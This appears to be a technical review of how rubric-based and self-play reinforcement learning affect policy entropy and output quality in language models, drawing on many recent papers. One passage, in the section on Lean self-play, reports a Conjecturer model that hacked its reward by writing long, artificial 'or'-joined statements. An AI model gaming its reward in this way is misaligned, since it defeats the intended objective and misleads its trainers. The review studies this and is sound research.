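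In direct comparisons, RcRL beat the static policy 71.4 percent of the time. It won 40.0 percent of comparisons with the untrained Qwen3-8B, a model twice its size, while the original 4B model won 12.1 percent. Motwani and colleagues write in the ICML abstract that other methods "plateau or collapse" within a few hundred steps. In the full paper's abstract they mention only a plateau, which fits these results better because the static policy still beat the original model.

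The second test, Creative Writing Bench v3, used three judges. It scores each story against a rubric, and the researchers added direct comparisons with the original model:

| Judge | Rubric score: original model | Static rubric | RcRL | Comparisons won: static rubric (%) | RcRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 61.1 | 69.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.8 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 59.2 |
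| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.9 | 65.4 |

Claude gave RcRL's stories a slightly lower rubric score than the original model's, but preferred them in 59.2 percent of direct comparisons. The difference in rubric scores may be noise. But RcRL trains a policy to win comparisons, so a pairwise test could favor it even if a reader scoring each story separately would rate both models' stories about the same.

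People's preferences are better evidence, especially for fiction. *LitBench* (2025), a test of judges on pairs of stories from Reddit, cites research in which style explained language models' verdicts more often than substance did. It also found that training judges to reason before giving a verdict made them worse at judging creative writing, although reasoning had made Liu and colleagues' judges harder to exploit.

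Motwani and colleagues asked three annotators with professional writing experience to compare 500 pairs of stories, each with one story by RcRL and one by the original model. The stories were shown in random order, and the annotators didn't know which model had written which. They preferred RcRL's story 70.5 percent of the time. All three agreed on 70.8 percent of pairs, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55. Their preference for RcRL was weakest on coherence, at 61.5 percent, and they showed no sign of favoring longer stories.

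With 500 pairs, chance can't explain the preference, but the annotators didn't compare RcRL with a policy trained on a static rubric. Their verdicts confirm that training improved the stories, but only language models have judged whether the schedule or pairwise grading improved them further.

In the published examples, the original model's story about a hacker on a first date repeats a passage about banned trading cards almost word for word, while RcRL's version does not. Both versions end by explaining their moral, even though one of the 13 criteria is to convey themes without moralizing conclusions.

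RcRL also worked on other models. The trained models' win rate against their untrained versions rose from 54.6 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 percent at 14 billion, and reached 76.4 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers also tuned the learning rate for the larger models and used 12 stories per group instead of eight for the largest, so the rise isn't due to size alone.

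### What each part contributed

Motwani and colleagues trained more policies, each with one or more parts of the method changed, to find out which parts mattered. GPT-5.2 judged all of these policies. LechMazur, the third fiction test, scores how well a short story includes ten required elements.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | FictionBench, won (%) | Creative Writing, won (%) | Creative Writing, rubric score | LechMazur |
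|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.4 | 77.0 |
| Static rubric, absolute grading | 57.5 | 61.1 | 48.5 | 80.3 |
| The same with random dropout | 65.7 | 55.4 | 49.8 | 80.9 |
| Static rubric, pairwise grading | 69.6 | 68.2 | 47.6 | 82.0 |
| Schedule, absolute grading | 55.7 | 61.4 | 49.8 | 79.6 |
| Schedule, pairwise grading (RcRL) | 73.9 | 69.3 | 50.1 | 80.9 |
| RcRL without the extra weight on the newest criterion | 72.1 | 66.1 | 49.3 | 81.4 |
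| RcRL, random order 1 | 73.9 | 51.4 | 49.1 | 80.9 |
| RcRL, random order 2 | 79.6 | 62.1 | 49.7 | 80.2 |
| RcRL, random order 3 | 81.0 | 72.1 | 50.8 | 80.2 |

Pairwise grading made a larger difference than the schedule on FictionBench, adding 12.1 points with a static rubric and 18.2 with the schedule. The schedule added 4.3 points with pairwise grading and lowered the score by 1.8 with absolute grading, but both differences are within the test's margin of error.

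The main run introduces basic skills first and originality last, on the theory that a writer should learn to be coherent before trying to be original. Random orders did at least as well on FictionBench, which makes the schedule's effect harder to assess. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the gains come from concentrating on one criterion at a time, whatever the order. That is reasonable, but removing the extra weight on the newest criterion lowered performance by only 1.8 points.

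Win rates on Creative Writing Bench also varied from 51.4 to 72.1 percent across the runs with random orders, a wider range than most of the differences the table is meant to show. Random order 1 has exactly the same FictionBench and LechMazur results as the main run, which may be a copying error.

Averaged over all four orders, the schedule with pairwise grading scored 77.1 on FictionBench, compared with 69.6 for static pairwise grading, and its rubric score was 2.3 points higher. But its win rate on Creative Writing Bench was 4.5 points lower, and it scored 1.4 points lower on LechMazur. The strongest support for the schedule is Creative Writing Bench's Elo rating, which is based on comparisons with other models. All four orders received ratings between 1,421 and 1,638, well above the 1,195 for static pairwise grading. But these ratings are hard to interpret because the highest-rated order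 won barely half of its direct comparisons with the original model.

Static pairwise grading may also differ from RcRL in more than the schedule. The paper does not specify whether the static judge considered each criterion separately or gave one verdict on the whole rubric. If it gave one verdict, RcRL received seven times as many verdicts per pair on average, which alone could make its reward less noisy.

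Starting with basic skills may be more useful when later skills depend on them. *RuCL* (2026) applies this idea to questions about images, adjusting the weights of its criteria so that the model learns to perceive a picture correctly before it learns harder reasoning. The trained model reached an average accuracy of 60.06 percent, 7.83 points above the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but that gain comes from the training as a whole, not just the schedule.

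Motwani and colleagues also tried rewarding variety directly, with a bonus for stories whose internal representations in the model differed from those of the rest of the group. With this bonus, the FictionBench win rate fell from 73.9 to 60.0 percent, although the LechMazur score rose from 80.9 to 82.2. Adding a KL divergence penalty lowered the FictionBench win rate to 50.5 percent, leaving almost none of the gain.

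### Health questions

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench conversations with 13 general medical criteria, adding one every 50 steps. The first three are correct facts, no harmful advice and no invented details. A later one is appropriate uncertainty, which Moonshot's rules may have discouraged in K2.

They tested policies on the full benchmark and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated:

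| Reward during training | Gain on full HealthBench (%) | Gain on the validated subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Static rubric, absolute grading | 8.26 | 7.53 |
| HealthBench's own rubric for each conversation | 13.52 | 10.52 |
| Schedule, absolute grading | 13.40 | 23.87 |
| Schedule, pairwise grading (RcRL) | 14.60 | 25.38 |

Thirteen general criteria beat rubrics written for each conversation, but only by about one point on the full HealthBench benchmark. The researchers had drawn them partly from HealthBench's rubrics, so the criteria already reflected what the benchmark rewards.

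Most of the gain here came from the schedule. With absolute grading, it nearly matched the full method, whereas on FictionBench it did no better than a static rubric. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria. A judge can check whether a single answer lists a treatment's side effects, but it is harder to score a single story for a clear plot structure. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models for creative writing, also favors comparisons over absolute scores for such texts.

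Saturation may also contribute to the difference. Once every answer lists the side effects, the schedule soon gives half the weight to a new criterion. On fiction, a new criterion may add little, because an unreliable score for plot is followed by an unreliable score for character.

Both explanations are plausible, but the HealthBench experiment did not include a static rubric with pairwise grading, so pairwise grading alone might have produced much of the gain.

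### The entropy evidence

Motwani and colleagues report entropy for the fiction runs as a ratio, the policy entropy at the end divided by the policy entropy at the start. There are four combinations of grading and schedule, and they give figures for three:

| | Static rubric | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute grading | 0.73 | not reported |
| Pairwise grading | 0.83 within 300 steps | 0.93 |

The paper plots entropy over time only for RcRL and for the static rubric with absolute grading. RcRL's curve stays nearly flat, while the other declines steadily. The 0.83 appears only as a single number in the text. The paper mentions five seeds for the win-rate curves but not for entropy, and it gives no entropy figures for random dropout, the random orders or the HealthBench runs.

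The second row of the table is the best evidence that the schedule matters. Both policies trained with pairwise grading, but the static one lost 17 percent of its entropy within 300 steps, more than twice what RcRL lost in its whole run. Motwani and colleagues call this a "rapid entropy collapse", which is a strong term for a 17 percent drop. This is only one comparison, and part of the difference may come from judging each criterion separately rather than from the schedule.

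The effect of pairwise grading is less clear. The values in the first column aren't directly comparable, because the 0.73 with absolute grading is from the end of training and the 0.83 with pairwise grading is from an early point. If the run with absolute grading also lasted 1,300 steps, it lost an average of about 6 percent of its starting entropy per 300 steps, far less than the 17 percent with pairwise grading. But entropy often falls fastest at the beginning, so the two runs might look similar at step 300. These figures don't show that pairwise grading preserves entropy by itself. They also don't show whether the schedule would preserve it under absolute grading, because they don't include that combination.

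The paper gives two reasons for RcRL's stable entropy. One is that pairwise rewards keep separating the stories, so updates don't shrink as they do when absolute scores saturate. This explains why the policy keeps learning, but it is an odd reason for high entropy, since continued updates usually lower entropy.

The other reason is that the schedule changes the objective before the policy can overfit to it. Whether that preserves entropy depends on what the new criterion rewards. Suppose a story can open with description or action, and the policy chooses each half the time, an entropy of 0.69 nats. Training on a first criterion that rewards description moves the split to 90/10, or 0.33 nats. If the next criterion rewards action, the split can move back toward 50/50. If it also rewards description, the split may go to 99/1 and the entropy to 0.06 nats. A static rubric that rewarded description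 and action equally would have kept the split near 50/50 from the start, so in this example disagreement between the criteria preserves entropy with or without a schedule.

The learning rates may also have differed. RcRL used 0.000005. For the static rubric with absolute grading, the researchers tried nine rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001 and kept the best-performing one, but they don't report which it was. If it was much higher than RcRL's, that alone could have moved the static policy's probabilities further from their starting values and lowered its entropy more.

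The researchers also measured repeated word sequences in the stories. The repetition score was 11.51 for the original model, 13.58 for the policy trained with a static rubric and absolute grading, and 7.52 for RcRL. They did not report a score for static pairwise grading. RcRL's stories repeat less than the original model's even though its entropy is slightly lower, so higher entropy can't explain the improvement. Some of the static policy's stories also contained stray symbols mid-sentence.

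Neither measure shows whether the eight stories in a group differ from one another. *Policy Split* (2026), which trains a model to answer in a normal and a high-entropy mode, measured this directly on creative tasks. One of its measures uses BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a text shares with others. It compares each of eight answers with the other seven and subtracts the average BLEU score from 1, so a higher result means more variety. The high-entropy mode scored higher than both the original model and a strong baseline that also used entropy to guide training. Applying the same calculation to RcRL's groups would show whether its policy still writes different stories or tells much the same story in different words.

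## Entropy in other training with moving objectives (Absolute Zero and others)

Rubric Curriculum RL ended its fiction run with 93 percent of its starting entropy, but there were too few runs to attribute this to the changing criteria. Other training methods also change the objective during training. Some use a model to keep writing new tasks for the policy, and others give the policy hints early in training and later remove them. Entropy often falls in these methods too, and some methods maintain it with a fixed objective.

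### Why entropy falls during training

An update lowers entropy when it makes likely tokens even likelier. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this with the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together.

The relation follows from a short calculation for one choice of token. Let p_a be the probability of token a and A_a its advantage. A language model computes a raw score for each token and then converts the scores to probabilities. Raising token a's score by a small amount changes the entropy H by −p_a(log p_a + H) times that amount. If an update of size η raises each score by ηA_a, the total change is

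ΔH ≈ −η Σ p_a (log p_a + H) A_a = −η Cov(log p, A)

The last step holds because −H is the average of log p. The update is idealized, since an ordinary one also scales each change by the token's probability.

In the earlier example, a story can open with description or action. If the policy chooses description 90 percent of the time, its entropy is 0.325 nats. If the judge gives description a reward of 1 and action a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are +0.1 for description and −0.9 for action. The covariance is 0.198, and with η = 0.1 the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.020. An exact calculation gives a new entropy of 0.306. If the rewards are swapped, the covariance changes sign and the entropy rises to 0.345.

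A new objective therefore raises entropy only where it favors tokens that the policy now finds unlikely.

GRPO complicates this because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and most tokens in any answer, good or bad, had high probability under the policy. Rewarding a good answer therefore tends to lower entropy, and penalizing a bad one tends to raise it.

Jin and colleagues tested this by training their mathematics model either only on tokens with positive advantages or only on tokens with negative advantages. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the positive-only run, slightly below the 0.018 of unmodified GRPO, and at 0.884 in the negative-only run. They conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. This describes the balance over whole answers, and individual tokens can differ. In the story example, penalizing the rare opening also lowers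 entropy.

*UloRL* (2025) narrows the cause further, to tokens in correct answers that the policy already predicts with high probability. Excluding these tokens from training raised entropy in all three models tested. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that reinforcing high-probability tokens in correct answers makes entropy fall faster. But in that paper, entropy also fell faster when training put more weight on tokens at points where the policy was uncertain, while extra weight at points where it was nearly certain had little effect. The two papers therefore disagree somewhat about how much near-certain tokens matter.

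*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* objects that Cui and colleagues' estimate unreasonably assumes that different states (the prompt plus the text so far) are equivalent. This objection affects predictions of entropy over a whole training run, but not the direction in which entropy changes for a single choice like the one above.

### Absolute Zero

In Absolute Zero, one model learns by writing programming tasks and solving them. Software runs the code in each task to check that the task is valid and to find the correct answer. The model earns rewards as *proposer* for useful tasks and as *solver* for correct solutions.

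Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder this way. To check whether the tasks changed, they collected 800 tasks from different points in training and had the 7B model attempt each one eight times, before and after training. Later tasks were harder and led to longer answers, so the proposer did keep changing the objective.

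Chae and colleagues plot entropy for both models and for a 3B run with a frozen proposer, where the proposer role received no updates. Entropy still collapsed in all three runs, at different rates. The frozen-proposer run kept higher entropy than the standard 3B run, the opposite of what we would expect if changing the tasks preserved entropy.

Chae and colleagues suggest that the standard run lost entropy faster because the model received updates in both roles, doubling the pressure on it. They did not test this, but Jin and colleagues' results make it plausible. In their ordinary GRPO runs, entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. A direct test would give the standard and frozen runs the same number of updates. If the explanation is right, much of the difference in entropy loss should disappear.

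The comparison has other weaknesses. It consists of one pair of curves for the smaller model. If the frozen run still used the same network for both roles, training the solver could have changed the tasks somewhat. In the standard runs, the proposer's text had consistently higher entropy than the solver's, so a different mix of the two texts could affect the overall entropy curve.

Chae and colleagues also changed the reward for proposing tasks to 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the share of attempts that solve the task. The reward is 1 if half the attempts succeed and 0 if all of them succeed or all fail. The change had little effect on entropy and lowered final validation accuracy by 2 percent.

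Chae and colleagues found some evidence that self-play preserves variety in another sense. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has become repetitive gains little from extra attempts. The trained models did better than the original ones with few attempts and worse with many, but the loss with many attempts was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the changing tasks limited this loss by making the training data more varied. They did not test this by training a matching model on a fixed set of tasks.

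Absolute Zero changes the tasks but still grades each answer as right or wrong. Rubric Curriculum RL can change which of two stories counts as better for the same prompt. This can reverse a token's advantage in the same context under the covariance formula, whereas a new programming task mostly creates a new context. Absolute Zero is therefore good evidence that new tasks alone don't keep entropy up, but weaker evidence about whether new criteria do.

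### One self-play scheme with two update rules

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied a similar system at Stanford and changed the rule for updating the solver. Their task was to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. They began with 3,323 problems and three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2:

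1. The *Conjecturer* receives a problem that the system has not yet solved and writes a simpler, related one.
2. The *Solver* makes eight attempts at each original and new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The *Guide*, a judge that stays frozen, scores each new problem for its relevance to the original and for clarity, using a short rubric.
4. The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score. The difficulty score is zero if no attempt succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30 percent in the batch. Otherwise it is the share of attempts that failed.

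The researchers compared two rules for training the Solver. CISPO, which is related to GRPO, uses rewards relative to a group of answers. REINFORCE^1/2 uses only problems that the Solver gets right in at most half of its attempts, and makes the correct proofs more likely.

With CISPO, the Solver's entropy collapsed, and its attempts at a problem became so similar that they tended to all succeed or all fail. The Conjecturer earns zero in both cases, so it received almost no reward and stopped learning. The system's estimated long-run solve rate was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play. With REINFORCE^1/2, entropy remained stable and the Conjecturer kept learning.

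Both runs created problems the same way and used the same proof checker, so the update rule caused the difference between them. CISPO's entropy also collapsed without self-play. Absolute Zero's double updates can't explain this collapse, since Bailey and colleagues gave the Solver and the Conjecturer separate weights.

The result also reverses the usual argument about moving objectives, because entropy in this system helped to keep the objective moving. The Conjecturer could keep producing useful new problems only while the Solver's attempts still varied.

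Jin and colleagues' finding suggests that reinforcing only correct answers is likely to cause collapse. REINFORCE^1/2 does this, but it may have avoided collapse because it is restricted to hard problems. It skips a problem if seven of eight attempts succeed, so it does not keep strengthening a method the Solver has nearly mastered, whereas if only one attempt succeeds, it reinforces a proof that the Solver seldom finds. *UloRL* does something similar for individual tokens.

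The restriction also means the training problems change as the Solver improves, even if nobody writes new ones. The experiment therefore doesn't completely separate the objective from the optimizer (the procedure that turns rewards into updates). Bailey and colleagues think the new problems also helped stabilize entropy under REINFORCE^1/2. Comparing the two rules can't confirm this, because both runs received new problems.

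New problems did help the Solver prove more theorems. The full system's estimated long-run solve rate was 7 percent higher than with REINFORCE^1/2 alone. With a frozen Conjecturer, the Solver soon mastered most of the problems it was given, and its solve rate fell between those of the other two setups.

But changing the problems did not always make them more useful. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer hacked its reward by writing long, artificial statements. More than 80 percent of these joined several claims with "or", compared with less than 10 percent of the original problems. The Solver received more problems it could learn from, yet its estimated long-run solve rate was 65.5 percent, compared with 67.1 percent with the Guide. The estimates are uncertain by about 1.1 points, so this gap is small. A version with neither the Guide nor unsolved problems to start from did no better than training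 without self-play.

### Rubrics that change, and entropy that still falls

*RuACT* (2026), from Zhejiang University and Huawei, compares entropy during rubric training. It trains Qwen3-4B on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. In ordinary GRPO training, 36 percent of the criteria were saturated and another 25 percent were *unreachable*, meaning none of the eight rollouts met them. Neither kind affects the advantages.

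RuACT treats saturated and unreachable criteria differently. Its Critic splits a saturated criterion into narrower ones that distinguish the current answers. The new criteria share the old one's weight, so the topic does not become more important. Its Teacher shows unreachable criteria to a frozen copy of the policy and trains the policy, which does not see them, to match the copy's token probabilities. The policy can often meet such criteria when told about them. In a test on 100 of them, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1 to 91 percent.

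Entropy fell over 200 steps with every version:

| Training | Entropy | Average of two medical tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | fell | 45.6 |
| Critic only | fell about as fast as GRPO | 47.1 |
| Teacher only | fell more slowly | 46.9 |
| Both | stayed well above GRPO for most of training | 48.2 |

The Critic, which changes the criteria, hardly affected entropy on its own. It still improved the answers, so rubric training can improve without preserving entropy. The Teacher probably slows the fall in entropy because it raises the probability of tokens that the policy would seldom choose without seeing the criterion. The full system kept more entropy than either part alone, so changing criteria may help in combination with the Teacher. Each version was run only once, so this difference could also be chance.

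RuACT also tested whether it is enough for rewards to differ more often. On a separate set of answers, its narrower criteria gave different rewards within 89 percent of pairs, up from 66 percent with the original criteria. Agreement with an independent judge rose from 57.7 to 60.8 percent. When the researchers assigned the narrower criteria to the wrong places, rewards still differed within 90 percent of pairs, but agreement fell to 53.6 percent. GRPO would have had more differences to learn from than with the original criteria, but many of those differences would have favored worse answers.

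### Hints that disappear

Early in training, RuscaRL includes some of the rubric's criteria in the prompt as hints, which makes high-scoring answers easier to produce. It later phases out the hints so that the policy has to meet the criteria without them. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran RuscaRL as a baseline in *RISE-RL*.

Entropy rose sharply in the Qwen3-4B run on writing but only fluctuated around its starting level in the Qwen3-14B run on chat. When most of the hints disappeared after about 100 steps, the reward collapsed in both runs. It partly recovered but was still below its early level after 500 steps. Some drop is natural because the earlier answers were written with hints. But the 4B policy finished at only 56.8 on WritingBench, barely above its original 56.1, while ordinary rubric training reached 70.9.

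Hou and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to write good answers with hints but did not transfer this skill to ordinary prompts. However, the collapse may depend on the setup. In RuACT's experiments with Qwen3-4B on medicine and science, RuscaRL did slightly better than GRPO, averaging 56.8 to GRPO's 56.5.

RISE-RL also uses hints, but handles the resulting answers separately. It selects important criteria that the policy often misses and has the policy write extra answers with those criteria in the prompt. It keeps an extra answer only if the full rubric scores it above the average of the ordinary answers. Training then makes the kept answers more likely without the hints, giving the most weight to tokens that have low probability when the hints are absent. After this early phase, ordinary GRPO continues alone.

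In runs with Qwen3-14B, the early phase raised entropy from 0.9 to 3.5 nats on writing and from 0.5 to 2.5 nats on health. An entropy of 0.9 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 2.5 tokens, and 3.5 nats to choosing among about 33. After the hints ended, entropy fell while benchmark scores kept improving.

When Hou and colleagues kept the hints throughout training, entropy stayed high, but the writing score fell 2.8 points from its peak. The average over three health tests was 71.1, barely above the 70.9 without hints and below the 73.1 reached by stopping the hints at step 60. A temporary rise in entropy may have helped the policy find better answers, but keeping it high did not help.

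Changing an objective can also produce a policy that is neither more varied nor better. The policy might learn a *conditional* strategy, with different habits for different cues in the prompt. RuscaRL's results would be an example if its policy learned to write well only when it was given hints. A policy might also *churn*, dropping one habit when it is no longer rewarded and learning another. Suppose training moves a policy from opening 99 percent of stories with description to opening 99 percent with action. It passes through a 50/50 split on the way, so entropy rises temporarily even though the policy is repetitive at both ends. Churn is less of a risk when old criteria remain in the rubric, as in Rubric Curriculum RL. Removing criteria does not always cause large-scale forgetting, since most of RARE's scripts still met the criteria that had been replaced.

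### Keeping entropy up with a fixed objective

Entropy can also stay high when the tasks and rewards never change. Jin and colleagues compared several ways to do this on the same mathematics problems:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final entropy | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 |
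| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 |

Clipping, GRPO's limit on changes to a token's probability, holds back rare tokens more than common ones. With the usual upper limit of 0.2, the update stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20 percent. A token at 1 percent reaches this limit at 1.2 percent, while a token at 90 percent never reaches it because its probability would have to exceed 100 percent. Raising the limit lets rare tokens gain more from each update.

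The lower limit keeps the probabilities of tokens in bad answers from falling too far. When Jin and colleagues tightened it from 0.2 to 0.12, final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.047. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical account of both effects. In its experiments on mathematics, adjusting the two limits was enough to prevent entropy collapse and improve pass@k.

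Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, act only on tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov clips their updates, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software verl, KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's benchmark average from 45.8 to 52.2, and Clip-Cov raised it to 50.3. Gains on a 7-billion-parameter model were about 2 points. In Jin and colleagues' tests, neither method improved average accuracy.

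Entropy-guided reweighting, Jin and colleagues' own method, multiplies the loss for tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls by 0.05 when entropy is below the target of 0.2 and rises by 0.05 otherwise. This changes the update but not which answers earn a reward. *STARE* (2026) is more selective, increasing the advantages of surprising tokens in good answers. Its analysis finds a critical value for this increase, beyond which a larger increase mainly affects how much entropy changes, not whether it rises or falls.

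A fixed reward can also favor rare solutions directly. If seven correct proofs in a group use induction and one uses contradiction, the reward could give the proof by contradiction extra credit. This would make unusual methods more likely, but it could also favor answers that are merely odd. In Rubric Curriculum RL, a bonus for unusual stories lowered the win rate on FictionBench.

Moving objectives and direct control of entropy can work together. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) combines a curriculum with KL penalties that are strongest for tokens with low entropy and high covariance, and argues that the curriculum adds protection against entropy collapse. That is plausible, since Jin and colleagues found that less varied training problems mostly lowered entropy. But a fixed but varied set of problems might provide the same protection.

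### Different words and different ideas

Policy entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which can differ greatly from the variety of ideas in the output. Suppose a policy writes stories of 500 tokens. One version picks among eight plots with equal probability at the first token, then always writes the same text for that plot. Its entropy is 2.08 nats at the first token and zero afterward, an average of 0.004 nats per token. Another version always tells the same plot but picks between two synonyms with equal probability at every token. Its entropy averages 0.69 nats per token, more than 160 times as high.

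Real policies are less extreme, and Jin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between entropy and the variety of answers during training. Entropy is therefore a useful warning sign when tracking one model on one kind of task. It is less useful for comparing methods that change the style or length of answers, as several rubric methods do.

Low entropy can also make a policy overconfident. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model gave higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. This effect was stronger when they pushed entropy down and weaker when they added a positive entropy bonus. Overconfidence is therefore a reason to avoid entropy collapse even if accuracy doesn't suffer, especially if users rely on the model's confidence.

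The policy that Jin and colleagues trained only on negative advantages had the highest final entropy of all, but its average accuracy in mathematics was 42.7 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for unmodified GRPO. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 73.5 percent of the mathematics problems at least once, compared with 71.3 percent for GRPO. On tests of coding and following instructions, the same measure was 44.3 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for GRPO, so any benefit of the extra randomness did not carry over to those tests.

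Hou and colleagues measured variety more directly. They had Qwen3-4B write six responses to each creative-writing prompt and scored each set on five aspects of diversity. The model trained with RISE-RL scored 5.8 percent higher than the original model, and its writing also improved on every measure of quality. Ordinary rubric training made coherence and style worse. Variety and quality can therefore improve together, but this result doesn't link the improvement to entropy, because the reported entropy curves come from the 14B model.
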